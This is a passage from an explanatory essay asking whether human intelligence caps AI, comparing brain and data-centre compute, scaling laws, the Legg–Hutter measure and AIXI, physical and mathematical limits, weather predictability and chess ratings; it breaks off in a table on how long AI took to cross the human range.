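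A brain runs on about 20 watts. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the computing equipment at the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle could draw 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. One gigawatt would power

1,000,000,000 ÷ 20 = 50 million

brains. The site doesn't do the thinking of 50 million people, because a machine may get much less thinking out of each watt.

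Signal delays make large brains less efficient, but a machine can be far larger before it has the same problem. A nerve signal travelling at 100 metres per second takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so in that time it covers 300 kilometres, two million times the length of the brain. Crossing a data centre one kilometre long takes about 5 microseconds, plus any delay in the network equipment.

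A machine that size could not also make full use of its faster clock. Cannell notes that a signal travels about 10 centimetres between spikes in a brain and about the same distance per clock tick in a computer. A signal would take about 1.5 million ticks to cross a 300-kilometre machine. Large AI systems handle such delays by giving each chip plenty of work to do between messages, which suits some tasks much better than others.

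### How many brains fit in a data centre

The usual measure of computing power is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a machine performs each second. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to do everything the brain does. The method he trusted most starts with an estimate that 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons, every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it would need 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s to match the brain.

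Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 floating-point operations per second are enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 are needed. Both estimates assume that someone has written the right software. He stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus on this, and that the people who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

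Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the computing power of that data centre, which SpaceXAI owns, at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents in late November 2026. The H100 is a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia. Epoch's method note, *Largest AI Data Center*, rates one at 1,979 trillion low-precision operations per second, so Colossus 2 has a peak of about 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Its computing equipment can draw about 946 megawatts. Dividing both figures by the number of brains gives:

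| FLOP/s needed to match one brain | Brains that Colossus 2 could match | Power per brain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 290 million | 3 watts |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith's best guess) | 2.9 million | 320 watts |
| 10^17 | 29,000 | 32 kilowatts |
| 10^21 | 3 | 320 megawatts |

A single site probably has enough raw computing power for many brains, though the number of brains is uncertain by a factor of thousands. If Carlsmith's best guess is right, the site uses 16 times as much energy per brain as a brain does.

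Carlsmith warned that operations per second are only part of what a computer needs, and Cannell thinks memory is the main constraint. By his estimate, one high-end chip from 2021 could already perform a brain's operations in real time but had less than a thousandth of the necessary memory. A brain-sized network has about 10^15 bits of connection strengths, so it must be spread across about a thousand chips. Together those chips have enough computing power for a thousand brains, but they can't run one brain a thousand times faster because they would have to move all the connection strengths from memory to the processors at every step. In Cannell's example, that movement alone takes about 300 kilowatts at 100 steps per second. If the chips instead run a thousand copies of the same network together, they can fetch each connection strength once per step and use it for every copy, which reduces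 the power needed to about 300 watts per copy.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. With the same ratio of memory to computing power, Colossus 2 could store only about 900 different brain-sized networks, although it might have the computing power to run millions of copies of one. Hardware of this kind is better at running many copies of one mind than at running a single copy faster. This applies less to current AI models, which are much smaller. A model with a trillion 8-bit connection strengths needs less than 1% of the memory in Cannell's figure, which helps explain how AI can write much faster than people.

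### DeepMind's list of digital advantages

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that computers have over brains and argue that all of them grow with computing power. The table adds the main limit on each.

| Advantage | How it grows with more compute | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Language models already read several books in seconds, and faster hardware raises the rate | Sensors, machinery and people outside the computer are slower |
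| Internal processing speed | Faster chips finish a chain of reasoning sooner, and more chips follow more lines of thought at once | Steps that depend on each other have to run in order |
| Working memory and memorisation | More hardware holds more information in use at once and stores more of what the system has read | Moving data takes time and energy |
| Independence from the hardware | The same program can move to a faster or more efficient computer, perhaps while it is running | The new computer has to be powerful enough |
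| Exact copying | Each additional block of chips can run another copy, including everything the original has learned | Identical copies may make identical mistakes |
| Sharing experience | More copies gather more experience, and each can pass it on directly | Watching another agent's decisions doesn't always teach a system to make good ones |

Of the advantages computers have over brains, copying is the least like anything people can do. Training a second heart surgeon takes well over a decade, however good the first one is, while copying a program takes as long as transferring a file. If a thousand identical copies each work on different cases, averaging the changes to their connection strengths lets every copy learn from all the cases. Human experts have to put what they know into words to share it, and much of it gets lost.

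Most of these advantages add speed or numbers rather than better ideas. Genewein and colleagues accept that running more copies of a system doesn't make any one copy more intelligent. But they find it hard to argue that billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would fall short of superintelligence. Shah and colleagues also think that automating current human abilities at much greater scale and speed could achieve things qualitatively beyond what people accomplish. This is most plausible for work that can be divided into parts, such as testing millions of candidate drugs in simulation.

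Digital computers have disadvantages too. Analogue hardware, which computes with continuously varying quantities as neurons partly do, could in principle use less energy. Genewein and colleagues also describe Neil Lawrence's argument that slow communication makes people more intelligent in one respect. Because people can exchange so little information, they have to form compact ideas about the world and each other, and a machine that can transmit everything has less need to. It is unclear how much this matters for systems that learn from human writing, which already contains many of those ideas.

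### Scaling laws

A larger computer is useful for making an individual system more intelligent only if AI improves with size. Researchers have measured this for language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text. The average prediction error falls in a regular way as the compute used in training grows, roughly following

error = floor + *a* × (compute)^(−*b*).

The floor is the error that no amount of compute would remove, because nobody can perfectly predict what a writer will say next. The rest is the reducible error, and the exponent *b* determines how fast it falls as compute grows. Early studies of language models found exponents of around 0.05. With that value, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. Halving the reducible error takes about a million (2^20) times the compute.

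These are steep diminishing returns, but nothing in the formula refers to people, so there is no reason to expect the curve to flatten at the human level. The curve also measures errors in predicting text, which differ from errors in useful work. Small improvements in each part of a task can produce a large improvement in the whole. If a system must get ten digits right to solve a sum, raising its accuracy on each digit from 50% to 90% raises its chance of solving the sum from 0.1% to 35%. Genewein and colleagues note that this kind of all-or-nothing scoring may explain some apparently sudden jumps in AI ability.

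Forecasts that infer ability directly from prediction error have done badly. In *Will scaling work*, an essay in the form of a debate, the sceptic extrapolates scaling curves and concludes that training an AI to write a scientific paper would take 10^35 operations. Colossus 2 would need about a million years to perform that many at its peak rate. But Genewein and colleagues report that by 2026 OpenAI's systems had written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with computer-checked proofs.

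The sceptic's curves covered only one way of using compute. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) attributes much recent progress to techniques that developers apply after the initial training. One lets a model use more compute on each answer by working through intermediate steps, and it has brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

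More compute is still no substitute for a good method. Genewein and colleagues point out that even in chess, searching through more possible moves is not enough to come close to the best play. The number of positions grows too fast, so strong programs rely on good methods for choosing which moves to examine. Better methods let the same hardware do more, which is why forecasters count improvements in algorithms as well as chips.

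### Effective compute and what could slow it

Effective compute combines hardware and algorithms in one figure. If a new algorithm achieves the same result with a third of the operations, it has the same effect as tripling the hardware. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth rates:

- 1.5 for computing power per dollar,
- 2.5 for spending on hardware,
- 3 for the efficiency of algorithms.

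The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth in effective compute each year. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, the same rate would cut the reducible error by 11% a year and halve it in about six years.

The assumed growth in spending of 2.5 times a year may already be too high. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together made $413 billion in capital investments in 2025, 84% more than in 2024, and expected to spend $600 billion to $700 billion in 2026, about 1.6 times the 2025 figure. Those totals include much besides AI chips, so spending on AI alone may have grown faster. Replacing 2.5 with 1.6 gives overall growth of about 7 times a year. If spending stopped growing, the other two factors would still give 4.5 times a year. Other estimates put the growth in algorithmic efficiency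 at 6 times a year instead of 3, which would double the total.

Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Genewein and colleagues describe several bottlenecks that could end this growth, and a possible remedy for each. For example, developers may run out of good text to train on later this decade, and training a model repeatedly on its own unfiltered output can make it worse. But a model often produces better answers when it spends extra compute on them, and developers can train the next model on those answers. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, improved in this way. The method works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, so data may remain scarce in fields that depend on human judgement.

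Cost is a bottleneck because a constant growth rate requires ever larger sums. Quartz cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that companies will need to invest $5.2 trillion in data centres by 2030. Income from AI could pay for some of this, and cheaper computing would make the money go further, but neither is certain to keep up with rising costs.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can fetch data, has not kept up with the speed at which they calculate. Cannell attributes this to geometry. Halving the size of the features on a flat chip lets four times as many transistors fit, but at best only twice as many wires can connect it to outside memory. Hennessy (2026), in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, adds that a chip can work on something else while it waits for data, but this doesn't overcome a limit on how much data arrives per second. Genewein and colleagues suggest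 that new kinds of hardware or better connections between chips could ease the problem.

Research also gets harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, but they say AI could supply the additional researchers. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after about 15 months. This assumes that AI can do the research and that its experiments don't need the same chips. Even a very fast researcher has to wait for a long training run to finish or a factory to make a new chip.

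Bengio and colleagues think AI progress could plausibly slow or plateau by 2030 because of data or energy shortages, continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically if AI contributes enough to AI research.

### Dettmers and Fu on the hardware wall

The computer scientist Tim Dettmers argued in his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that AI progress will slow. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), he argues that computation is a physical process with diminishing returns, that moving data is the main constraint, and that the graphics chips used for AI will not improve meaningfully. Dan Fu, his opponent on the programme, answers that developers waste most of the capacity they have. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises Fu's argument that training uses only about 20% of what the chips could do, and that answering users' requests often uses less than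 10%. Fu adds that current models reflect older hardware, because the newest data centres have not yet had time to produce models.

Even perfect use of the chips would increase training compute only fivefold, and only once. That equals about eight months of growth at tenfold a year. Fu's reply therefore shows only that the limit is further away than it looks.

Dettmers's argument is mainly about how much each chip can improve, while most of the recent growth at the largest sites has come from installing more chips. Companies can keep adding chips after the chips themselves stop improving, as long as someone is willing to pay. But if each further gain in ability needs many times more hardware, the money could run out.

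### Whether the brain is close to the efficiency limit

Cannell objects that engineers will have used up most of the possible gains in efficiency by the time machines match the brain. He calculates that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the physical limit for an object of its size, and that the chips of 2021 were within a factor of 10 to 100 of theirs. If the brain instead used a million times more energy than necessary, a computer that matched it could still become a million times more efficient.

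He also thinks the brain is slow because running faster takes more power. An artificial brain with memory and processing in the same place, as in a real brain, would use about 10 watts at the brain's own speed. It would need 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that speed and 10 megawatts at a million times. The fastest version would be hotter than the surface of the sun if it were packed into a skull.

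A machine doesn't have to fit into a skull, though. It is easy to supply ten kilowatts to a room-sized machine and remove the heat, even if longer wires raise the figure somewhat. At a thousand times brain speed, a signal could cross more than 100 metres between steps, so distance wouldn't be a problem either. By Cannell's own figures, a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a person looks physically possible, but engineers lack hardware that combines memory and processing on that scale.

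Using more energy to make computers faster also has limits. *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* assumes that a chip's power use rises with the square of its clock speed, so running it twice as fast takes four times the power and twice the energy for the same task. Using more chips doesn't fully solve this, because some steps have to wait for others. If 1% of a task has to run in sequence, no number of chips can make it more than 100 times faster.

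In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, readers questioned whether efficiency is the right measure. One argued that birds may use energy very well, but planes are far better at getting from New York to London quickly. Another responded to an estimate that the electricity to run one brain-sized AI would cost $2,000 a year, saying this is trivial compared with the value of its work. Energy per thought matters to an animal that has to find its own food, but a company can buy more electricity as long as the machine earns enough to cover the bill.

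Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) argues that there is much more room for improvement than Cannell allows. It estimates a possible gain of about 200 times for current types of chip, close to his figure, but several million times for entirely different hardware before it reaches physical limits. For software, it estimates a possible gain of about a trillion times, because software could learn far more efficiently than people, who spend little of their lives in focused study and have to learn from whatever material is available. Forethought calls this a rough research note, and much of the software figure is guesswork.

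The software estimate starts from a useful comparison. If Carlsmith's best guess is right, a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations in 30 years. Colossus 2 can perform that many in under six minutes. If that much computing were enough to learn what an adult knows, developers would have built human-level AI long ago. So either the brain does much more computing than Carlsmith thought, or current AI learns far less from each operation than people do. In the second case, better algorithms could bring large gains without new hardware.

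Other critics argue that superintelligence would need far more power than an industrialised country has, because it would have to match a whole society of brains rather than one. Whether they are right depends mostly on how much computing a brain does. The DeepMind standard is at least 100,000 person-years of expert work. If a brain needs 10^15 FLOP/s, a machine doing that work in one year with hardware as efficient as Colossus 2 would draw about 32 megawatts, a small fraction of what one large site uses today. At 10^17 FLOP/s, it would draw 3.2 gigawatts, about as much as three such sites. At 10^21 FLOP/s, it would draw 32 terawatts, more than the whole world's energy use, and the critics would be right as long as hardware and software stayed the same.

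## Limits that physics and mathematics set on any intelligence

Better hardware and cheaper electricity could remove many of the limits engineers face today, but some limits would remain for any mind. If one of them lay at the level of the most intelligent people, human intelligence would be a ceiling. Checking this requires a scale of intelligence that doesn't depend on people. The best-known candidate is the Legg–Hutter score, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter set out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007).

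### How the Legg–Hutter score works

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far. It can represent a person, a program or a mouse.
- μ is a task, which sends the agent observations and rewards in response to its actions.
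- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that task, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task on a chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the task's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so simple tasks count most.
- Σ adds up the results over all computable tasks, and Υ(π) is the agent's score.

The weights reflect Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

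Suppose there are only three tasks. In the first, the agent earns a reward whenever it presses a different button from the last one. In the second, it can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and earn a larger one on the way down. The third is chess. The program lengths and rewards below are illustrative, and real programs would be much longer.

| Task | K (bits) | Weight | Chess program | Person | Perfect machine |
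|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating buttons | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Slide | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Score** | | | **0.0010** | **0.1567** | **0.1572** |

The chess program gets less than 1% of the person's score because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards.

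The perfect machine scores only 0.3% more than the person, although it earns twice the reward at chess. Nobody knows what a real person would score, but the example shows that a small lead on this scale can hide a large lead at complex tasks, which are often the ones people care about.

### AIXI, the top of the scale

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, has the highest possible score. It works like this:

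1. It treats every computable task as a hypothesis about its situation, and starts by giving simpler hypotheses higher probabilities.
2. After each observation, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lower the rest.
3. It calculates the expected reward of every possible course of action, averaged over all the hypotheses.
4. It takes the first step of the best one, then repeats the process.

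AIXI performs best on average but doesn't win at every task. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner offers a player twenty $10 notes, one at a time. Saying yes wins the note, so a sensible player keeps saying yes, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note. A player who doesn't notice the pattern might say no and survive. AIXI also has to learn which world it is in, so even the most intelligent possible agent makes mistakes.

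No computer can run AIXI. Finding the shortest program for a task would require knowing which shorter programs eventually finish, and no general method can determine that. Even with the right value of K for every task, considering every possible future would take far too much computing. The score cannot be computed exactly either, so Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, looked for a practical test that approximates it.

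Programs can get closer to AIXI with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of it for each equal gain. They also suggest that training a large model to predict text is a limited approximation of how AIXI makes predictions. The argument gives current methods some theoretical support, though the researchers call it incomplete.

AIXI is at the top of the intelligence scale, and every real machine is below it. We can't infer from this how far below AIXI people are, or how close to it a machine with finite time and memory could get.

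### Criticisms of the score

The score depends on the choice of reference machine. Legg and Hutter argue that the choice matters little, because any reference machine can simulate any other using a translation program. Switching machines therefore adds at most the length of that program to K, and they expect the program to be short for any reasonable machine.

But K is an exponent, so a 100-bit translation program could change a task's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. In the toy case, suppose the new reference machine has chess built in, so that chess takes 1 bit, the buttons 10 and the slide 12. The chess program now scores 0.5 and the person about 0.25, which reverses their ranking although neither player has changed. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice.

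*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them. Another objection is that most computable tasks interest no one. Genewein and colleagues consider restricting the score to tasks that matter to people now or might in future, but someone would then have to choose those tasks, and AIXI would lose many of its guarantees.

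The score is therefore a poor measure of how far a particular machine is ahead of people. But it shows that intelligence can be defined precisely without giving the human level a special place.

### How far away the physical limits are

The Legg–Hutter score ignores the cost of computing, on which physics sets several limits:

- **Landauer's principle** sets the least energy needed to erase one bit of information. It equals *kT* ln 2, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant.
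- **Bremermann's limit** is the fastest rate at which a given mass can process information. It equals *c*²/*h* bits per second per kilogram, where *c* is the speed of light and *h* is Planck's constant.
- **The Bekenstein bound** is the most information that can fit in a region of a given size and energy.
- **The speed of light** is the fastest that any signal can travel.

This table compares these limits with current AI hardware and a 1.4-kilogram brain that performs 10^15 operations a second on 20 watts. The comparison is rough. It treats each operation as one bit, and an H100 chip with its circuit board as a one-kilogram object with a radius of 10 centimetres.

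| Limit | Value | Room above the brain | Room above current machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer | 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit at room temperature | 7 million times | 100 million times |
| Bremermann | 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram | 10^35 times | 10^35 times |
| Bekenstein | 2.6 × 10^43 bits × mass in kilograms × radius in metres | 10^27 times | 10^30 times |
| Speed of light | 300,000 kilometres per second | 3 million times | 2 times |

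The Landauer figures overstate the room for improvement. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, they fall to 7,000 and 100,000. Cannell's estimates are much lower still because he includes the energy needed to switch reliably and to send signals along wires. But a reversible computer, which avoids erasing information, could in principle do the same calculation with less energy than the Landauer limit.

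The Bremermann and Bekenstein limits are too high to constrain computers in practice. Matter computing near Bremermann's limit would be more like a nuclear explosion than a computer, and an object that stored as much information as the Bekenstein bound allows would be a black hole.

Of these limits, only the speed of light is close to what machines already achieve, and it limits how large a fast mind can be. Light takes about 42 milliseconds to travel the length of the Earth's diameter, 28 times as long as a nerve signal takes to cross a brain. Each part of a planet-sized machine could still think quickly, but its opposite sides would be slow to coordinate.

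### Undecidable and intractable problems

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if the prediction is "runs forever". The predictor would be wrong about this program, so no such predictor can exist.

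Rice's theorem extends this result to almost every question about what a program does. The blogger Reginald Raye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, concludes that one superintelligence could generally understand another only by simulating it. This conclusion is too strong, because the theorem rules out only a method that works for every program, and programmers often prove useful facts about particular ones.

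Undecidability applies equally to any mind that works by computation, so it can't be placed above or below the human level. People would escape it only if their thinking relied on physics that no computer can simulate, as the physicist Roger Penrose has proposed. That would be a reason to expect a limit on machines, but nobody has found such physics in the brain.

Other problems are solvable but may take too long. Suppose a plan involves *n* yes-or-no choices, and the only way to find the best plan is to check all 2^*n* combinations. In a year, a brain making 10^15 checks a second could handle about 75 choices. Colossus 2, almost three million times as fast, could handle 96. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit, could handle only about 274.

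Extra speed hardly helps when the best method is to check every possibility. Whether many practical problems are like this depends partly on P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no.

Even so, that would rule out only a fast method that works in every case. In 2006 mathematicians found the shortest possible tour of 85,900 points, although checking every tour would have been infeasible. Estimates of how hard problems are may also be wrong. Genewein and colleagues list, among recent AI results, candidate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how long certain problems must take to solve. Complexity theory gives no single level of intelligence at which progress stops, since a mind with better methods can solve larger problems than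 one that is only faster.

### Chaos and the two-week limit on weather forecasts

In a chaotic system, small errors grow quickly. If they double every day, measuring the starting conditions ten times more accurately extends a forecast by only about 3.3 days (log₂ 10). Measuring them a million times more accurately extends it by about 20 days.

Weather may be even harder to predict. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large weather systems and then spread to them. Each improvement in measurement would then extend the forecast by less than the one before. If halving the error added one day, halving it again added half a day, and so on, even perfect measurements could not add more than two days in total. This is the strict meaning of the "butterfly effect", and it would limit any forecaster,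 however intelligent.

Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-by-day forecasts at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces that figure to a 1966 report on an early computer model of the atmosphere, in which errors doubled every five days. Estimates from newer models are about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

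Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model. For 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to make the forecast match the weather that followed. This cut the ten-day forecast error by 86%. In 61 cases run with more precise arithmetic, forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and had detectable skill for 33 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments relied on knowing the later weather. The forecasts might still show that the atmosphere is predictable for a month, if the adjustments made the starting conditions more accurate. But the adjustments could instead have compensated for GraphCast's faults. On the fourth day, the adjusted conditions cut the error by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in another AI model, Pangu-Weather.

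Vonich and Hakim (2026) strengthened this doubt with a follow-up experiment in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. They left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, which cut the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% from adjusting the starting conditions. Adjusting the model separately for each day cut the error by 87%. A good match with past weather is therefore weak evidence that the starting conditions were right, and Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that the atmosphere is predictable for 30 days.

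AI weather models also seem to leave out the rapid growth of tiny errors that is supposed to cause the limit. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) compared versions of Pangu-Weather that use time steps of different lengths. In the 24-hour version, tiny errors grow slowly and forecasts stay useful for 9.3 days. In the 1-hour version, errors grow much faster, more like those in physics-based models, but forecasts stay useful for only two days.

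Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the difference to training data that omit small, fast changes. The models can learn the average effect of those changes without reproducing the errors the changes cause. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) also found that four recent AI models that forecast probabilities failed to capture how rapidly very small errors grow at first.

Vonich and Hakim have suggested that small-scale errors may do little to large weather systems. That is possible, but a model without the butterfly effect can't show how strong that effect is in the real atmosphere.

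Forecasts of average conditions already extend beyond two weeks. Winn (2026), in *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out*, reports that a machine-learning method doubled the accuracy of a leading physics-based forecast two to six weeks ahead, and for the first time beat forecasts based on long-term climate averages. According to *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026), the method learns each model's systematic errors and corrects its probabilities. Lorenz's argument doesn't rule this out, because predicting that a two-week period will probably be colder than usual is easier than predicting the weather on a particular day.

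An earlier supposed limit on weather forecasting turned out to apply only to one method. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasting from past data would need about 10^30 years of records, but AI models do it with about 40 years. The estimate assumed that forecasters would search for a past day almost identical to the present one. Neural networks instead learn patterns that also apply to days outside their training data.

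The limit on weather forecasting, whether it is two weeks or four, comes from the atmosphere and is far beyond what people could forecast without computers. Other chaotic systems have different limits, so chaos does not cap prediction at any single level of intelligence.

### Missing observations

Some questions can't be answered from the available data. Suppose 70% of people reply to a survey and 60% of them say yes. The share of all the people surveyed who would say yes could be anywhere from 42%, if everyone else would say no, to 72%, if everyone else would say yes. A superintelligence with only these figures could not narrow the range without making assumptions about the people who didn't reply.

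Raye gives two more examples: most traces of the past no longer exist, and some questions about cause and effect can't be answered without an experiment, however much observational data there is. How much the evidence can settle depends on the question, not on whether the investigator is more intelligent than people.

### No-free-lunch theorems

Sceptics sometimes argue that mathematics rules out superintelligence, citing the no-free-lunch theorems that David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s. Roughly, the theorems show that all methods of prediction or search perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

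If all sequences of 0s and 1s of a given length are equally likely, no predictor can do better than a coin toss at guessing the next digit. Someone who sees 0, 1, 0, 1 may predict 0, but of the two five-digit sequences that begin this way, one ends in 0 and the other in 1.

If this argument were sound, the same average would show that a physicist is no better than a mouse at prediction, yet physicists predict eclipses. The world has regularities, and a mind that exploits them does better than one that doesn't. The theorems show that every successful learner needs assumptions that suit its world, but not that human brains already have the best assumptions, or enough time and memory to make full use of them.

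### Deutsch's argument that people can explain anything

David Deutsch offers a more interesting objection in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.
2. People are universal in a similar way, because they can create explanations of any kind and use tools to extend their memory and speed.
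3. So if something has an explanation, people can in principle understand it.
4. A higher kind of mind, able to understand things that people never could, is therefore impossible.

The second step is the most doubtful. A person with a pencil and enough paper could carry out any program's instructions without understanding what they achieve. Deutsch's argument also depends on the claim that human creativity has no blind spots, which doesn't follow from the mathematics of computers.

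Even if he is right, universality does not determine speed, memory or what a person can understand in a lifetime. A 1980s home computer with unlimited storage could also run any program, but far more slowly than a modern data centre. A person who did one calculation a second for 80 years, without sleeping, would complete about 2.5 billion. An H100 chip can perform that many in just over a millionth of a second.

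Deutsch can reply that people may use computers too, but he would then be counting the machine's contribution as human ability. His argument is also compatible with Bostrom's quality superintelligence, which only has to do things that people can't do in practice.

No known limit from physics or mathematics lies at the human level. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop at that level, particularly if many systems work together. That is a judgement about what engineers can build, and no theorem guarantees that they will succeed.

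## Scores from games and other tasks with a clear measure

Even if physics allows minds far more intelligent than the best human ones, machines might not reach that level. Games are a direct way to check, because every game has a definite result and programs have reached the level of the best players in several of them. Shah and colleagues gave chess as their first example when they argued that human ability is not a ceiling for AI.

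### How far ahead chess programs are

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. The difference between two ratings predicts a player's expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where *d* is the player's rating minus the opponent's. Equal players can each expect 50%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

Shah and colleagues compared the 3643 rating of the top chess program of 2024 with the highest rating any person had reached, Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014. The program's lead is 761 points, so its expected score against a player with Carlsen's rating is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−761/400)), or about 98.8%.

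They call this an "expected win rate", but the score counts each draw as half a win. When DeepMind's AlphaZero played 100 games against the chess program Stockfish in 2017, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, for a score of 64%. A score of 98.8% could mean that the program wins 98.8% of its games and loses the rest, or that it wins 97.6% and draws the rest.

A bigger problem is that people and programs are rated in separate pools. ChessBase's *Fritz 21 Handbook* warns that program ratings come only from games between computers. Only the differences between ratings matter within a pool, so if testers added 500 points to every program, their predictions for games between programs would stay the same, but the programs' lead over Carlsen would grow by 500 points. The Swedish Chess Computer Association, which has rated programs since the 1980s, lowered its whole list by 100 points in 2000 because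 the top ratings looked too high compared with people's.

Even rating lists for chess programs differ. Kaufman noted in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?* that two lists roughly matched at ratings around 3500 but differed by 200 to 250 points for programs at the level of strong amateurs. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 in one variant of chess and 3829 in another.

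Even allowing for this uncertainty, programs are far ahead of the best human players. If the 2024 program's rating were 300 points too high on the human scale, its expected score against Carlsen at his peak would still be 93%.

In 2014 the chess program Stockfish beat Hikaru Nakamura, then the world's fifth-highest-rated player, in a four-game match. Nakamura had help from an older chess program in two games and started a pawn ahead in the other two. Stockfish won each half of the match 1½–½, without its libraries of openings and endgames. Four games is a small sample, but the handicaps favoured Nakamura. In 2020 Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11 could play the world champion on equal terms with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time, or about seven seconds to the champion's two hours.

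In November 2026 Stockfish had a rating of about 3650 on the main list of CCRL, a volunteer testing group. That is 768 points above Carlsen's peak, which again gives an expected score of 98.8%. The rating has hardly changed since 2024, yet the program has continued to improve. Its developers reported a gain of up to 46 points for Stockfish 18 over version 17, and up to 44 more for Stockfish 19, released in September 2026.

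Draws probably explain much of the discrepancy. In the forum thread *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?*, Graham Banks, a CCRL tester, explains that the group starts its games from balanced positions. The best programs search so deeply that they draw most of their games against each other from these positions, so their ratings bunch together. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, two nearly perfect programs will have almost the same rating even if one understands difficult positions better. A flat rating can therefore mean that the test can no longer measure improvement.

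### How long AI took to cross the human range

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, estimates how long chess programs took to go from the level of a human beginner to that of the best players. It starts with a 1957 program rated about 800, although the source of that figure is unclear. It ends in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902, above any rating a person has achieved. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that a player is stronger overall.

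The starting date for Go is also rough. Early Go programs did not play in rated tournaments, so Grace (2020) relied on informed guesses in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. The dates for draughts, or checkers, come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*. The table also covers a video game (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, 2020) and a test of naming objects in photographs (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, 2020).

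| Task | Time to reach beginner level | Time to cross the human range | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | about 4 years, and less than 10 | about 38 years, to 1994 | solved in 2007 |
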